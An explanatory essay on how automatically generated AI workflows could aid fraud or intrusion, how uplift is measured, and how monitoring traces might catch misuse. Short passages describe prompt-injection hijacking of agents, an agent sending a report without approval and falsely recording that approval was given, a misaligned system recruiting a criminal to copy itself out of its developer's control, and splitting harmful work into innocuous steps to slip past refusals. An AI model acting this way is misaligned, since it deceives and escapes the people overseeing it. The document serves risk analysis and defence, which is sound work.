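# Misuse of automatically generated AI workflows, and how monitoring can reduce it

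## What a generated workflow is and how it could be misused

In a generated workflow, software rather than a person chooses the steps for carrying out a task and their order. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans the steps, assigns each one to an AI model or another program, and runs them. AI models usually perform many of the steps. Businesses already use such systems to produce software and do routine commercial work, but people could also use them to commit fraud or break into computers. Researchers have therefore begun to study how much these systems would help someone do that, and whether a person monitoring the system could notice in time to stop it.

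### From a request to a workflow

Suppose an employee of a bicycle shop asks an AI system to write a report on the electric bicycle market and email it to three colleagues. The system reads the request with a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language-related tasks. On its own, the model can only take in and produce text. It can write a plausible report from what it learned in training, but it cannot look up last month's sales or send an email.

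To do that, the model needs tools, which are pieces of software it can call, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. The developer describes each tool to the model and specifies the form a call must take. The model writes a call in that form, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model as text.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. Other definitions put more weight on independence. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words. Independence matters less for misuse, because a person can use an agent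 to commit fraud while approving every step.

The bicycle report takes five steps: search for recent sources, extract the sales figures and prices, check them against one another, write the report, and send it. Together these steps form a workflow, which *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) defines as an executable organization of multiple steps for solving a task. The steps can use different models or ordinary programs. For example, a small, cheap model might extract the numbers and an ordinary program might compare them. A programmer could design this workflow by hand. If software designs it instead, either by trying many candidate designs in advance or by drawing up a plan for the specific request, it is a generated workflow.

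Anthropic uses "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow paths that a programmer fixed in code, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Yue and colleagues use "workflow" for both and distinguish them by how much structure exists before the run starts. The broader definition is more useful for studying misuse because either kind of system can cause harm.

### Template, run graph and trace

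"The workflow" can mean three different objects, and Yue and colleagues give each its own name. The *template* is the reusable specification. They describe it by five parts:

$$(V, E, \Phi, \Sigma, A)$$

$V$ is the set of steps, and $E$ is the set of links between them, such as the link from search to extraction, which uses the search results. $\Phi$ contains each step's settings, such as the writer's instructions or the choice of model. $\Sigma$ is the rule that determines which steps run and when. $A$ lists the changes the system may make, such as adding a translation step when a source is in a foreign language. The template for market reports exists before anyone has named a market.

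The *run graph*, which Yue and colleagues call the realized graph, is the structure that the system uses for one request. Half the sources on electric bicycles are in German, so the system adds the translation step and the graph has six steps. A request about office chairs might use only the original five. In some systems the template is little more than a set of permitted steps and a rule for combining them, and the system builds a new graph for every request.

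Running the graph leaves a *trace*,

$$\tau = \{(s_t, a_t, o_t, c_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

a record that lists, for each moment $t$, the state of the system, the action it took, what it observed as a result, and the cost in time, money or computation. The trace of the bicycle report would contain the search terms, the page that failed to load, the second attempt, the draft, and the addresses to which the email went.

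A monitor is a person or program that reads requests, plans, actions or traces and flags or stops suspected misuse. What it can find depends largely on which of the three objects it reads. It can inspect a template once, before anything runs, however many runs follow. But a template that collects pages, pulls out names and numbers, writes a text and sends it would be equally useful to a market researcher and a scammer, and if the template is only a vocabulary, there is little to inspect.

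The run graph adds the links for a particular request. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be permitted, but a link that carries the file's contents into an email to an outsider should raise concern. People find such connections hard to spot unaided. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which volunteers reviewed actions that agents had proposed, half of them malicious. The approval screens tested did not improve detection of violations that depended on several intermediate steps, and the paper recommends displaying the dependencies between steps. Only 20 volunteers used each version of the screen, so the results are tentative.

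Only the trace records what happened in a run, including the search terms and addresses used. Because the trace grows during the run, a monitor that reads only the first few entries has much less information, but one that waits for the complete trace can detect harm only after it has happened.

A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because it judges the request harmful. This can happen at any step of a workflow. The model that lays out the plan may decline, or the plan may go ahead and the model that writes the text may decline halfway through. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on artificially generated traces and found that they flagged refusals as misuse. A refused request leaves alarming words in the trace but no harmful act, so a monitor that reacts to the words will mistake the refusal for misuse.

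### Misuse, and three things that resemble it

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to do harm. For example, someone could change the bicycle-report workflow to research a hospital's staff instead of a market and, instead of a report, write messages meant to trick them into giving up their passwords. The search, extract, check, write and send steps would all still work as they should. This is typical of misuse, which, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, can happen even when the system does what the user intends.

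*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds the condition that the use must go against the developer's intent. This makes no difference for a service whose terms forbid fraud, but it fits awkwardly when the user runs a downloaded model whose developer set no conditions and has no further involvement. The definition without this condition is therefore preferable.

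In agent error, the agent causes harm that nobody intended. For example, the extraction step might read thousands as millions, so the shop orders far too many bicycles. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real case in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The machine lost money, and Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

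An agent may also act against its user's wishes and, in some sense, do so knowingly. For example, the employee tells it to send nothing without approval, but it sends the report anyway and records that approval was given. Researchers call this misalignment. Shah and colleagues define it by the developer's intent, while Bengio and colleagues also allow for the intentions of users or society at large.

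In agent hijacking, the wrongdoer is someone other than the user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how an attacker places instructions in material that an agent is likely to read, such as a web page or an email. If the bicycle agent's search step retrieves such a page, the agent may follow the attacker's instructions and send the user's files to a stranger, because it receives instructions and data in one stream of text. In CAISI's tests on a Claude model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, which the testers had developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time.

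These distinctions matter for monitoring because the evidence is in a different place in each type of case. A monitor can catch a hijacked agent by comparing its actions with its user's request, since the two don't match. The same comparison would miss the password thief, because the agent does what the thief asked and the request itself is the problem. Real cases can also mix the types. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's control.

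### Uplift and the choice of baseline

To say that a workflow helps a wrongdoer is to make a comparison. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, and those other tools are the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, take as their baseline the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available to a determined user, and measure uplift as a ratio:

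$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A value of 1 means the AI system made no difference. They also recommend testing the AI system alone to learn whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its output.

The market report shows how much the result depends on the denominator. In an invented example, 40 of 100 people with no business training produce an acceptable report in an afternoon with the generated workflow.

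| Baseline | People who succeed with it, of 100 | Uplift ratio of the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 8 | 5 |
| Search engine and existing market-analysis software | 20 | 2 |
| An open-weight model | 32 | 1.25 |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download and run. The workflow performs identically in every row, but an advocate could truthfully report that it multiplies people's ability by five or increases it by a quarter, depending on which row they use. The search-engine row measures what AI as a whole has changed. The open-weight row is more relevant to a company deciding whether withholding its own product would achieve anything. Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding quantity marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies.

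An open-weight baseline has its own weakness because it changes with each new release. If each release gives an uplift of 1.25 over the one before, four releases multiply people's performance by about 2.4, though no single comparison would look alarming.

Published safety policies do not agree on a baseline for comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of cyberattack capability at which companies promise extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold uses a world "without generative AI" as its baseline, while OpenAI's thresholds don't specify one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a company threshold based on "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and finds that the company never defined how much uplift is material.

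The ratio is also hard to interpret when nobody succeeds without AI, because the denominator is zero and $U$ becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has made a new capability possible, but in a small study it may be luck. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 60% of the time. Uplift can also be negative, since a person who trusts a wrong answer can end up worse off than one who had only a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

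*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three ways an attacker can do better: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach richer or better-defended victims. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as the number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. A workflow that let one person make ten times as many attempts, each no more likely to succeed, would therefore raise expected harm tenfold. But a trial that scored every participant on a single attempt would record an uplift of 1, meaning no improvement.

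Trials must also give participants a generated workflow to use if they are to measure its effect. Vaccaro and colleagues list workflows and tools among the conditions that can amplify uplift, so a study in which participants had only a chat window does not measure how much a generated workflow would help them.

### The two claims

Generated workflows may make complex harmful tasks easier to carry out. They could help a person who lacks the skill for some step, or one who has the skill but can't repeat the work often enough to make it profitable. *WISE-Flow* (2026), a paper on workflows for customer-service agents, acknowledges in its ethics statement that its method could be repurposed for large-scale abusive automation, and recommends confirmation steps before high-impact or irreversible actions. This is a predicted risk rather than an observed one. Testing whether generated workflows make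 harmful tasks easier requires a stated baseline. Showing that the workflow itself makes the difference also requires a comparison with people who use the same model without a workflow.

The claim about defence is that monitoring can reduce the resulting misuse. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring as detecting an attempt to reach dangerous capabilities and then responding in a way that prevents severe harm, so detection is not enough if the response comes too late. Monitoring also requires access to the workflow's traces. A company can read the traces of workflows that run on its own servers, but not those of an open-weight model on a stranger's computer. The number of offenders a monitor catches is therefore an incomplete measure of how much misuse it prevents, since some of those caught may continue with an unmonitored model.

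## How software designs a workflow without a human designer

The simplest way to generate a workflow is to ask a language model for a plan. Given the request for the bicycle report and a list of tools, a model can write out the five steps and indicate which depend on which. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, measured how well models do this on 2,146 test tasks, which ranged from chains of software calls to household how-to questions. Each task came with a reference workflow, and a plan's score depended on how far it overlapped with the reference:

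$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's steps that match the reference in a valid order, and $r$ is the share of the reference's steps that the model found. If the reference has five steps and the model proposes six, four of which match, then $p = 4/6$, $r = 4/5$ and the score is 0.73. In a stricter version of the test, steps count only if the links between them also match.

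GPT-4 scored 67 out of 100 for putting steps in order but only 52 for identifying the links between them. It could often list the steps without working out which ones needed the results of others. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scoring also penalises sound plans that differ from the reference plan.

Nobody knows whether a plan written in one go will work until it runs, so most research on generated workflows runs candidate designs and uses the results to improve them.

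### Propose, run, score and repeat

Many of these methods share one loop, which El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, call sample-evaluate-iterate. In simplified form:

```
archive = starter workflows, each with its score
repeat T times:
    examples = some of the workflows in the archive
    new      = workflow that a model writes after reading the examples
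    score    = result of running new on the practice tasks
    add (new, score) to the archive
return the workflow with the highest score
```

A person supplies the practice tasks, a way of scoring the answers, a few starter workflows and the number of rounds, $T$. The search produces a workflow that can run on new tasks of the same kind. Picking the highest-scoring workflow from many partly rewards luck, so researchers test it on tasks that were not used in the search.

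### Agents written as code

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave this field its name. Most earlier methods had only reworded a model's instructions and left the arrangement of steps unchanged. Hu and colleagues instead had a model write the whole agent as a Python program, which can in principle express any combination of steps, instructions and tools. They describe every such method by the designs it can express (the search space), how it decides what to try next (the search algorithm), and how it scores a design (the evaluation function).

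Meta Agent Search starts from an archive of hand-built designs, including one in which several copies of a model debate the answer. The designer, GPT-4, reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and writes the code for it. It then reviews its draft twice to check that the idea is new. The system runs the program on practice questions, and if errors occur, the designer can try up to five times to fix them. The system then adds the program and its score to the archive. The researchers supplied fewer than 100 lines of supporting code, so the designer only has to write one function that takes in a task and returns an answer.

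The search ran for 25 or 30 rounds, and later designs reused parts of earlier ones. On a set of visual puzzles, the third round produced a program that wrote several answers, refined them and combined the best. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 each introduced a different kind of feedback on draft answers, and the best program combined all three. Hu and colleagues ran the generated code in isolated environments and inspected it by hand, because even code written without malice can delete files or do other damage.

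### AFlow's tree of workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) kept workflows as code but changed how the search proceeds. It also narrowed the search by fixing the choice of model and its output format, so the designer changes only the instructions and the code that connects the steps. The designer can use ready-made groups of steps called *operators*, such as "review and revise" or "ensemble", which produces several answers and combines them.

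AFlow uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and each branch, which would be a possible move in a game, is a change that turns one workflow into another. Each round of the search has four stages.

The system first selects a workflow to improve, choosing among the best so far and the blank starting template. It picks workflow $i$ with probability

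$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is the score of workflow $i$, and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. $\lambda$, set to 0.2, determines how much weight the equal chance gets, and $\alpha$, set to 0.4, determines how strongly the second term favours the leaders. In an invented example, three workflows with scores of 80, 78 and 70 out of 100 would have chances of about 61%, 31% and 8%. The weakest still gets an occasional turn, since a change to it might open up a better line of designs.

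Next, a model reads the selected workflow, a log of the workflow's answers, and a record of the changes already tried on it and whether each one helped. The model then makes a single change. The system runs the new workflow five times on the practice problems, because the same workflow can give different answers on different runs. It then adds to the selected workflow's record whether the change helped, so that later rounds can avoid repeating a failure. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores stop rising.

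In one run on school mathematics problems, the software started with a one-step workflow and no instructions. It added an operator in each of rounds 2 and 3, and improved the instructions in rounds 8 and 10. Accuracy fell in round 5, when the software added a reviewer that changed answers without reworking the problem, and again in round 14, when it added a step that rephrased each question and put too much emphasis on discounts. The software continued its search from better workflows instead of these two.

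### FlowSteer's trained designer

The designer in AFlow is an ordinary commercial model, and everything the search learns is stored in the tree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSteer*, trained the designer itself, so that it can lay out a new workflow for each request without a fresh search. They define a workflow graph as

$$\mathcal{G} = (V, E, \text{attr}), \qquad \text{attr}(v) = (\text{op}(v), \text{param}(v), \text{prompt}(v))$$

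$V$ and $E$ are again the steps and the links between them. Each link is an ordered pair $(u, v)$, where step $v$ runs after step $u$ and uses its output. For each step $v$, $\text{op}(v)$ is the type of operation, chosen from a library of twelve that includes planning, programming, testing and verifying. $\text{param}(v)$ contains the step's settings, and $\text{prompt}(v)$ is the instruction for the model that carries out the step. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of links leads back to its starting step. A special loop structure handles steps that must repeat.

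The designer starts with an empty graph. On each turn it reasons briefly and makes exactly one edit, such as adding a step, deleting one, rewriting an instruction or setting steps to run in parallel. A program called the canvas holds the graph, checks the edit and reports whether it worked, and if not, why. The designer reads the report before its next edit. When it declares the graph finished, a separate model, the executor, runs it:

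$$y_q = \text{Execute}(\mathcal{G}_\tau, q, \mathcal{M}_{\text{exec}})$$

where $q$ is the request, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{exec}}$ is the executor and $y_q$ is the answer. In this notation $\tau$ is the record of the designer's editing session, not the trace of a finished workflow as in the previous section, and $\mathcal{G}_\tau$ is the graph that the session produced. Training adjusts the designer's parameters, $\theta$, to make its average reward as large as possible. That average is

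$$J(\theta) = \sum_{q} D(q) \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau \mid q)\, R(\tau)$$

$D(q)$ is the probability that training draws request $q$ from its collection of tasks. $P_\theta(\tau \mid q)$ is the probability that the designer, with parameters $\theta$, produces editing session $\tau$ for that request, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the session. The inner sum averages the reward over possible sessions, and the outer sum averages the result over requests.

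Training rewards the designer for a well-formed graph, and adds a reward for a correct answer only if the graph is well-formed. Without this condition, the designer might learn to stop early or submit a trivial graph. The executor's parameters stay fixed during training, and users can later replace the executor with a different model without retraining the designer.

### When the structure is settled

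These systems fix the structure of a workflow at different times, and Yue and colleagues use that difference to organise the field. Meta Agent Search and AFlow fix it in advance, producing one program that the bicycle shop would use for every market report. The program can still contain branches, such as an instruction to repeat a failed search once, but they must be in place before the request arrives. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaptFlow* that one fixed workflow copes poorly with varied tasks. Their method sorts new tasks into groups of similar questions and adapts a shared workflow to each group, using only the questions, not their answers.

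FlowSteer builds a graph for each request. *HierFlow* (2026) goes further by searching while it handles the request. It divides the task into subtasks, runs a small tree search for each one, and uses the results to revise the division.

Other systems change the structure after the work has begun. If the bicycle workflow finds contradictory sales figures in two sources, such a system might add a checking step or create another agent to investigate. This makes it harder to predict what the workflow will do or cost, because its structure can change until the run ends.

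### How much generation adds

The three main systems all scored higher than the designs their developers compared them with. Scores in the table are out of 100.

| System and tasks | Plain model | Best hand-built design | Generated workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, reading comprehension | not reported | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Meta Agent Search, mathematics | not reported | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Meta Agent Search, graduate-level science | not reported | 31.6 | 34.6 |
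| AFlow, average of six test sets | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| FlowSteer, average of four mathematics and code sets | 75.4 | not reported | 88.7 |

The gain was smallest in science, where it was within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better arrangement of steps can prevent careless mistakes but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. If they are right, a generated workflow would be of limited use for tasks that depend on facts the model never learned.

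AFlow beats the best hand-built design by 4.3 points (given in its abstract as a relative gain of 5.7%). Zhang and colleagues also ran Meta Agent Search on the same six test sets, and it averaged 67.2, lower than the plain model. The two teams used different executors and mostly different questions, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that a search that succeeds in its inventors' tests can lower scores elsewhere.

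In the FlowSteer experiments, AFlow averaged 84.7 on four sets of mathematics and coding questions, 4 points below FlowSteer. Each set had 128 questions, so the difference is about 20 questions out of 512. The plain model solved three of 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, while FlowSteer solved eight. The designer had not been trained on this type of task.

Most of these results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, executors that are now old and weak. Zhang and colleagues also tested FlowSteer with stronger executors across twelve test sets. With the same trained designer, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 58.3 to 72.4, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose less, from 78.4 to 87.2.

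These tests cover harmless tasks in mathematics, question answering and code, where software can compare each answer with a known solution or run a program against prepared tests. Nothing in the tasks should cause the executor to refuse, and nobody is trying to stop it. The scores show that automatic design can improve results on problems of this kind, but they don't measure how well it would work for fraud or intrusion.

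### What the search costs

Every candidate workflow has to run on many practice problems. With 100 problems, AFlow's 20 rounds of five runs each would require 10,000 executions, each with several model calls. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that an AFlow search of up to 20 rounds cost about 44 US dollars. That is little compared with a programmer's wages, but the user also pays to run the finished workflow, which may make more model calls than a simpler design.

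El and colleagues calculated when the whole expense pays off. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search and $n$ the number of requests the workflow will handle. The generated workflow costs $c_g$ per request and gets a share $a_g$ of them right, while the hand-built one costs $c_h$ and gets $a_h$ right. The generated workflow is cheaper per correct answer when

$$\frac{C_0 + n c_g}{n a_g} < \frac{c_h}{a_h}$$

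Suppose a hand-built workflow costs 1 cent per request and is right half the time, so a correct answer costs 2 cents. If software finds a workflow that costs 1.1 cents per request and is right 60% of the time, and the search costs 20 dollars, the new workflow would recover that cost after 20,000 requests. If it instead cost 1.3 cents per request, a correct answer would cost about 2.2 cents even without the search, so it would never be cheaper than the hand-built one.

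El and colleagues ran experiments that followed the method of Meta Agent Search. The generated design became cheaper after about 15,000 examples on two of the four test sets, but never became cheaper on the other two.

The paper also tested whether the designer learns from its archive. When the designer saw all its earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search, the winning program averaged 52.2 on new questions, compared with 55.9 when the designer saw only the seven starter designs. The best starter scored 49.0 without any search. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from trying many designs and keeping the best, although the averages rest on only three runs. Showing the designer the seven highest-scoring designs so far gave 55.2, so choosing what it sees matters more than giving it a longer history.

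This result suggests that automatic design is a poor way to save money, but that conclusion depends on how much a correct answer is worth. Someone who earned 100 dollars from each success would pay a few extra cents for a higher success rate. Only whoever runs the search pays for it, and other people can then copy the workflow's code for free.

### When one agent is enough

A generated workflow usually gives each step to a separate agent with its own instructions, though the agents often run on the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether this separation helps. The researchers took workflows that AFlow had designed and had one agent carry out all the steps in a single conversation, taking on each role in turn. Across six test sets, the separate agents averaged 78.9 and the single agent 77.7. With workflows from OneFlow, the researchers' own search method,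 the single agent scored 79.4 and the separate agents 79.0.

The single agent was also cheaper on most of the test sets. It works in one conversation, so it can reuse the model's stored computations, while separate agents each have to process the background material again. Using a single agent cut the estimated total cost of running AFlow's workflows from about $6.30 to $4.10. This estimate assumes ideal reuse, because the researchers could not control how the commercial service stored its computations. There is no such saving when steps need different models, because one model cannot use another's stored computations.

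The single agent still followed a generated workflow and scored higher than the plain model, which averaged 72.9. The experiment shows that the number of agents made little difference, but it doesn't show that the arrangement of steps was useless.

*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) compares a workflow built by a model with one agent answering in a single pass. On ordinary benchmark questions, the single agent was about 12 points more accurate and cost far less. On harder tasks composed for the experiment, the workflow did better on an equal budget.

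*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on difficult tasks. The paper argues that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show what a workflow contributes, so it converts twelve existing datasets into harder tasks, many involving documents, charts or financial data. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, scored 30.8 as a single agent with tools. It scored 47.5 when it built and ran workflows on the same computing budget, and 51.4 after being trained to design them. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 32.1 with workflows but without that training, slightly more than the 9B model scored as a single agent.

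Guo and colleagues made the tasks harder partly by combining several questions into one, which suits a system that divides work into pieces, so the size of the gap depends on their choice of tasks. The experiment still compares the same model with and without a workflow, which is the comparison that matters for the claim about misuse. The workflow helped on long tasks with many parts. A person with a short, simple task would do better to ask a single agent.

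### What people still have to do

These systems do much of the technical work of building a workflow. A model plans the steps, puts them in order and chooses the tools. The system of Guo and colleagues can also create a new tool when its collection lacks one the task needs. Debugging is largely automatic too, since Meta Agent Search repairs programs that fail and FlowSteer's canvas shows the designer what is wrong with an edit. A user who cannot program could benefit if someone has packaged the system for ordinary use.

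Someone still has to set the goal and provide access to whatever the workflow needs. Hu and colleagues point out that their search requires only paid access to a model, not expensive hardware. The finished workflow may require much more, such as the email account needed for the bicycle report. People also supply the building blocks, which affect how well the system performs. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged FlowSteer's library from four types of operation to fourteen, its overall score rose from 63.6 to 74.6.

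People also decide what counts as success. Meta Agent Search and AFlow need practice tasks and a reliable way to score the results, and for many real tasks neither exists. Users of a trained designer such as FlowSteer's don't have to supply them, because its developers did so during training. But users must still judge whether the work is good, and a person who lacked the skill to write the market report may be unable to tell that its sales figures are wrong.

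## Why automation might make harmful tasks easier

Like ordinary projects, complex harmful tasks are difficult because they take several kinds of skill, many hours of work, and persistence when something goes wrong. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of the argument that AI could remove these difficulties. They expected more capable agents to complete, from start to finish, tasks that now take substantial human expertise and time. If an agent guides each step instead of the user, the result depends less on the user's skill, and untrained people could attempt tasks they would otherwise have no hope of finishing.

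### What automation could replace

A generated workflow can supply skill that its user lacks. *AutoAgent* (2025) presents this as an advantage. Building a system to manage investments normally requires knowledge of risk modelling and financial regulation. AutoAgent's users write no code. The software specifies the agents, writes any new tools, checks them for syntax errors and creates another agent to coordinate the rest. According to the paper, users can build sophisticated systems "with minimal domain expertise", which could be as useful to a fraudster as to an investor.

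Security writer Bruce Schneier describes a growing gap between skill and ability in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security. The two were the same for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and attacks of that kind required real understanding. So-called script kiddies understood little, but they could attack computers with programs others had written. As those programs spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap much faster, because current systems can carry out attacks with little detailed direction.

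People who have the skill may still lack the time. A fraudster who needs ten helpers has to pay them and trust them not to go to the police. Agents could do some of that work, although a model may refuse. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system in which a manager model divides a task among several agents, each operating its own virtual computer. On a set of easier web tasks, using four agents at once instead of one cut the median time, excluding delays in running the models, from 25 minutes to 8 and raised the success rate from 53% to 60%.

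A workflow can also recover when a step fails. In one of Koh and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to change a document's font to Times New Roman, but the font was not installed. The manager added a subtask to install it and apply it again. Koh and colleagues also tested the system on 36 desktop tasks and found that almost all the benefit of planning came from revising the plan after seeing the results of earlier steps. The system completed 9 tasks with no planning, 10 with a plan that the manager could not change, 17 when the manager could take up to five planning actions, and 21 when it could take up to ten.

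One person can run the same automatically generated workflow many times. *SkillFlow* (2026), which reuses skills distilled from earlier tasks, lists lower engineering and computing costs among its benefits. In Koh and colleagues' main tests, the manager model's average cost per task ranged from 21 to 90 US cents. At such prices, a fraudster could afford many failed attempts for each one that succeeded.

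### Three ways the harm could grow

Automation could let more people attempt harmful tasks, let each person make more attempts, or make experts more effective. In the invented example below, ten expert fraudsters each make 20 attempts a month. Each change triples the victims' losses.

| Change | People | Attempts each | Success rate | Loss per success (dollars) | Total loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
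| None | 10 experts | 20 | 10% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| More people | 10 experts and 100 novices | 20 | 10% for experts, 2% for novices | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| More attempts | 10 experts | 60 | 10% | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| More capable experts | 10 experts | 20 | 20% | 7,500 | 300,000 |

The losses are equal, but counting offenders would detect only the novices, while counting attempts would also detect the experts who make more attempts. Neither count would change if the same experts made the same number of attempts but were more successful. An experiment that recruits only novices would also miss any gain to experts.

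### How small improvements add up over ten steps

Automation could matter most in long tasks, because a modest chance of failure at each step makes it unlikely that the whole task will succeed. Take a purely hypothetical task with $n$ steps, all of which must succeed. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of every other attempt, and the workflow can retry a failed step up to $r$ times. The chance of completing the task is

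$$P = \left[1 - (1-p)^{r+1}\right]^n$$

The term $(1-p)^{r+1}$ is the chance that the first attempt at a step and all its retries fail. Without retries, the formula reduces to $p^n$. The first three rows of the table apply the formula to a ten-step task, and the last two relax its assumptions.

| Chance that an attempt at a step succeeds | Retries per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
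| 70% | none | 3% |
| 95% | none | 60% |
| 70% | two | 76% |
| 70% | two, but the workflow notices only half of its failures | 14% |
| 70%, except for one physical step at 10% | two, except none for the physical step | 8% |

A worker who would almost certainly fail a task will probably succeed if allowed two retries per step, without becoming any more skilled. Retrying a step is also much more efficient than restarting the task. A run with retries takes about 12 step attempts on average. Thirty runs without retries, each stopping at its first failure, would take about 97 and have only a 58% chance of producing at least one success.

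The assumption of independence often fails for real tasks. If a step fails because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, two more attempts will probably fail too, and the chance of success stays near 3%. Koh and colleagues compared their system with a single agent that could try each task up to eight times and stop as soon as it succeeded. Both stopped improving after about 200 actions, which suggests that persistence does not fix some failures. An early mistake can also spoil later steps. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of FlowSteer, the trained workflow designer, where a small error in dividing up the problem can grow as later steps build on it.

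Dependence between steps can also help an attacker. If all ten steps of an attack work on the 70% of targets that are poorly defended, and none work on the rest, the chance of completing the attack on a random target is 70%. If each step instead had an independent 70% chance of working, the chance of completing all ten would be about 3%.

A workflow can retry only the failures it detects. In tests of *HierFlow* on mathematics problems, an automatic checker's verdict on a part of the workflow agreed with the final result about 86% of the time. Many harmful tasks have no answer key, so checking could be less reliable. Chan and colleagues note that novices may also miss errors. They would then gain less from retries than the formula implies.

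Some steps cannot be retried after they fail. A suspicious victim may call the bank, or a service may close the account. In physical work, a failed step can take weeks, use up scarce material or injure the person doing it. One difficult physical step can undo most of what automation gains elsewhere, as the last row of the table shows.

### Whether the danger lies in the model or the workflow

Some researchers would object that any danger comes from the underlying language model. Zhang and colleagues, who developed FlowSteer, take roughly this position in a checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, where they write that they release no new models or datasets with misuse risks "beyond the underlying base LLMs". The argument for this view is reasonable. A workflow's language-model steps are requests to a model, so a model that refuses to write a fraudulent message should refuse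 whether the request comes from a person or a workflow. A model that agrees to write it was already dangerous without the workflow.

A model can do more with a workflow than without one. Guo and colleagues found this with a small model on difficult tasks, and Koh and colleagues found a larger difference on long web tasks. A single agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, completed 8.5% of the web tasks. When the same model also managed several such agents, the system completed 32%.

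A workflow can also weaken the model's safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that content filters and refusals work best when misuse is a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm comes from a long series of actions or from several agents working together. A request to shorten an email, for example, gives little indication of what the email is for.

The objection is stronger for short tasks and very capable models, which gained less from FlowSteer's workflows. As models improve, they may plan and recover from errors well enough that a separate workflow system adds little, but this would not make the harmful task any harder.

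### Existing tools and remaining obstacles

Criminals already have software for sending spam and breaking into computers, so a generated workflow may add little. In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader made the related point that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. This is true when everyone runs the same program, but an agent can try something else when its first approach fails, as Koh and colleagues' manager did with the missing font. However, Chan and colleagues note that agents built on the same model may share its weaknesses. A defence that stops one could then stop many others.

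Agents can also become more dangerous by using existing tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, gives password-guessing software as an example of a specialised tool that could make crime easier if widely adopted. It recommends tracking the adoption of such tools as an early sign of what criminals are becoming able to do.

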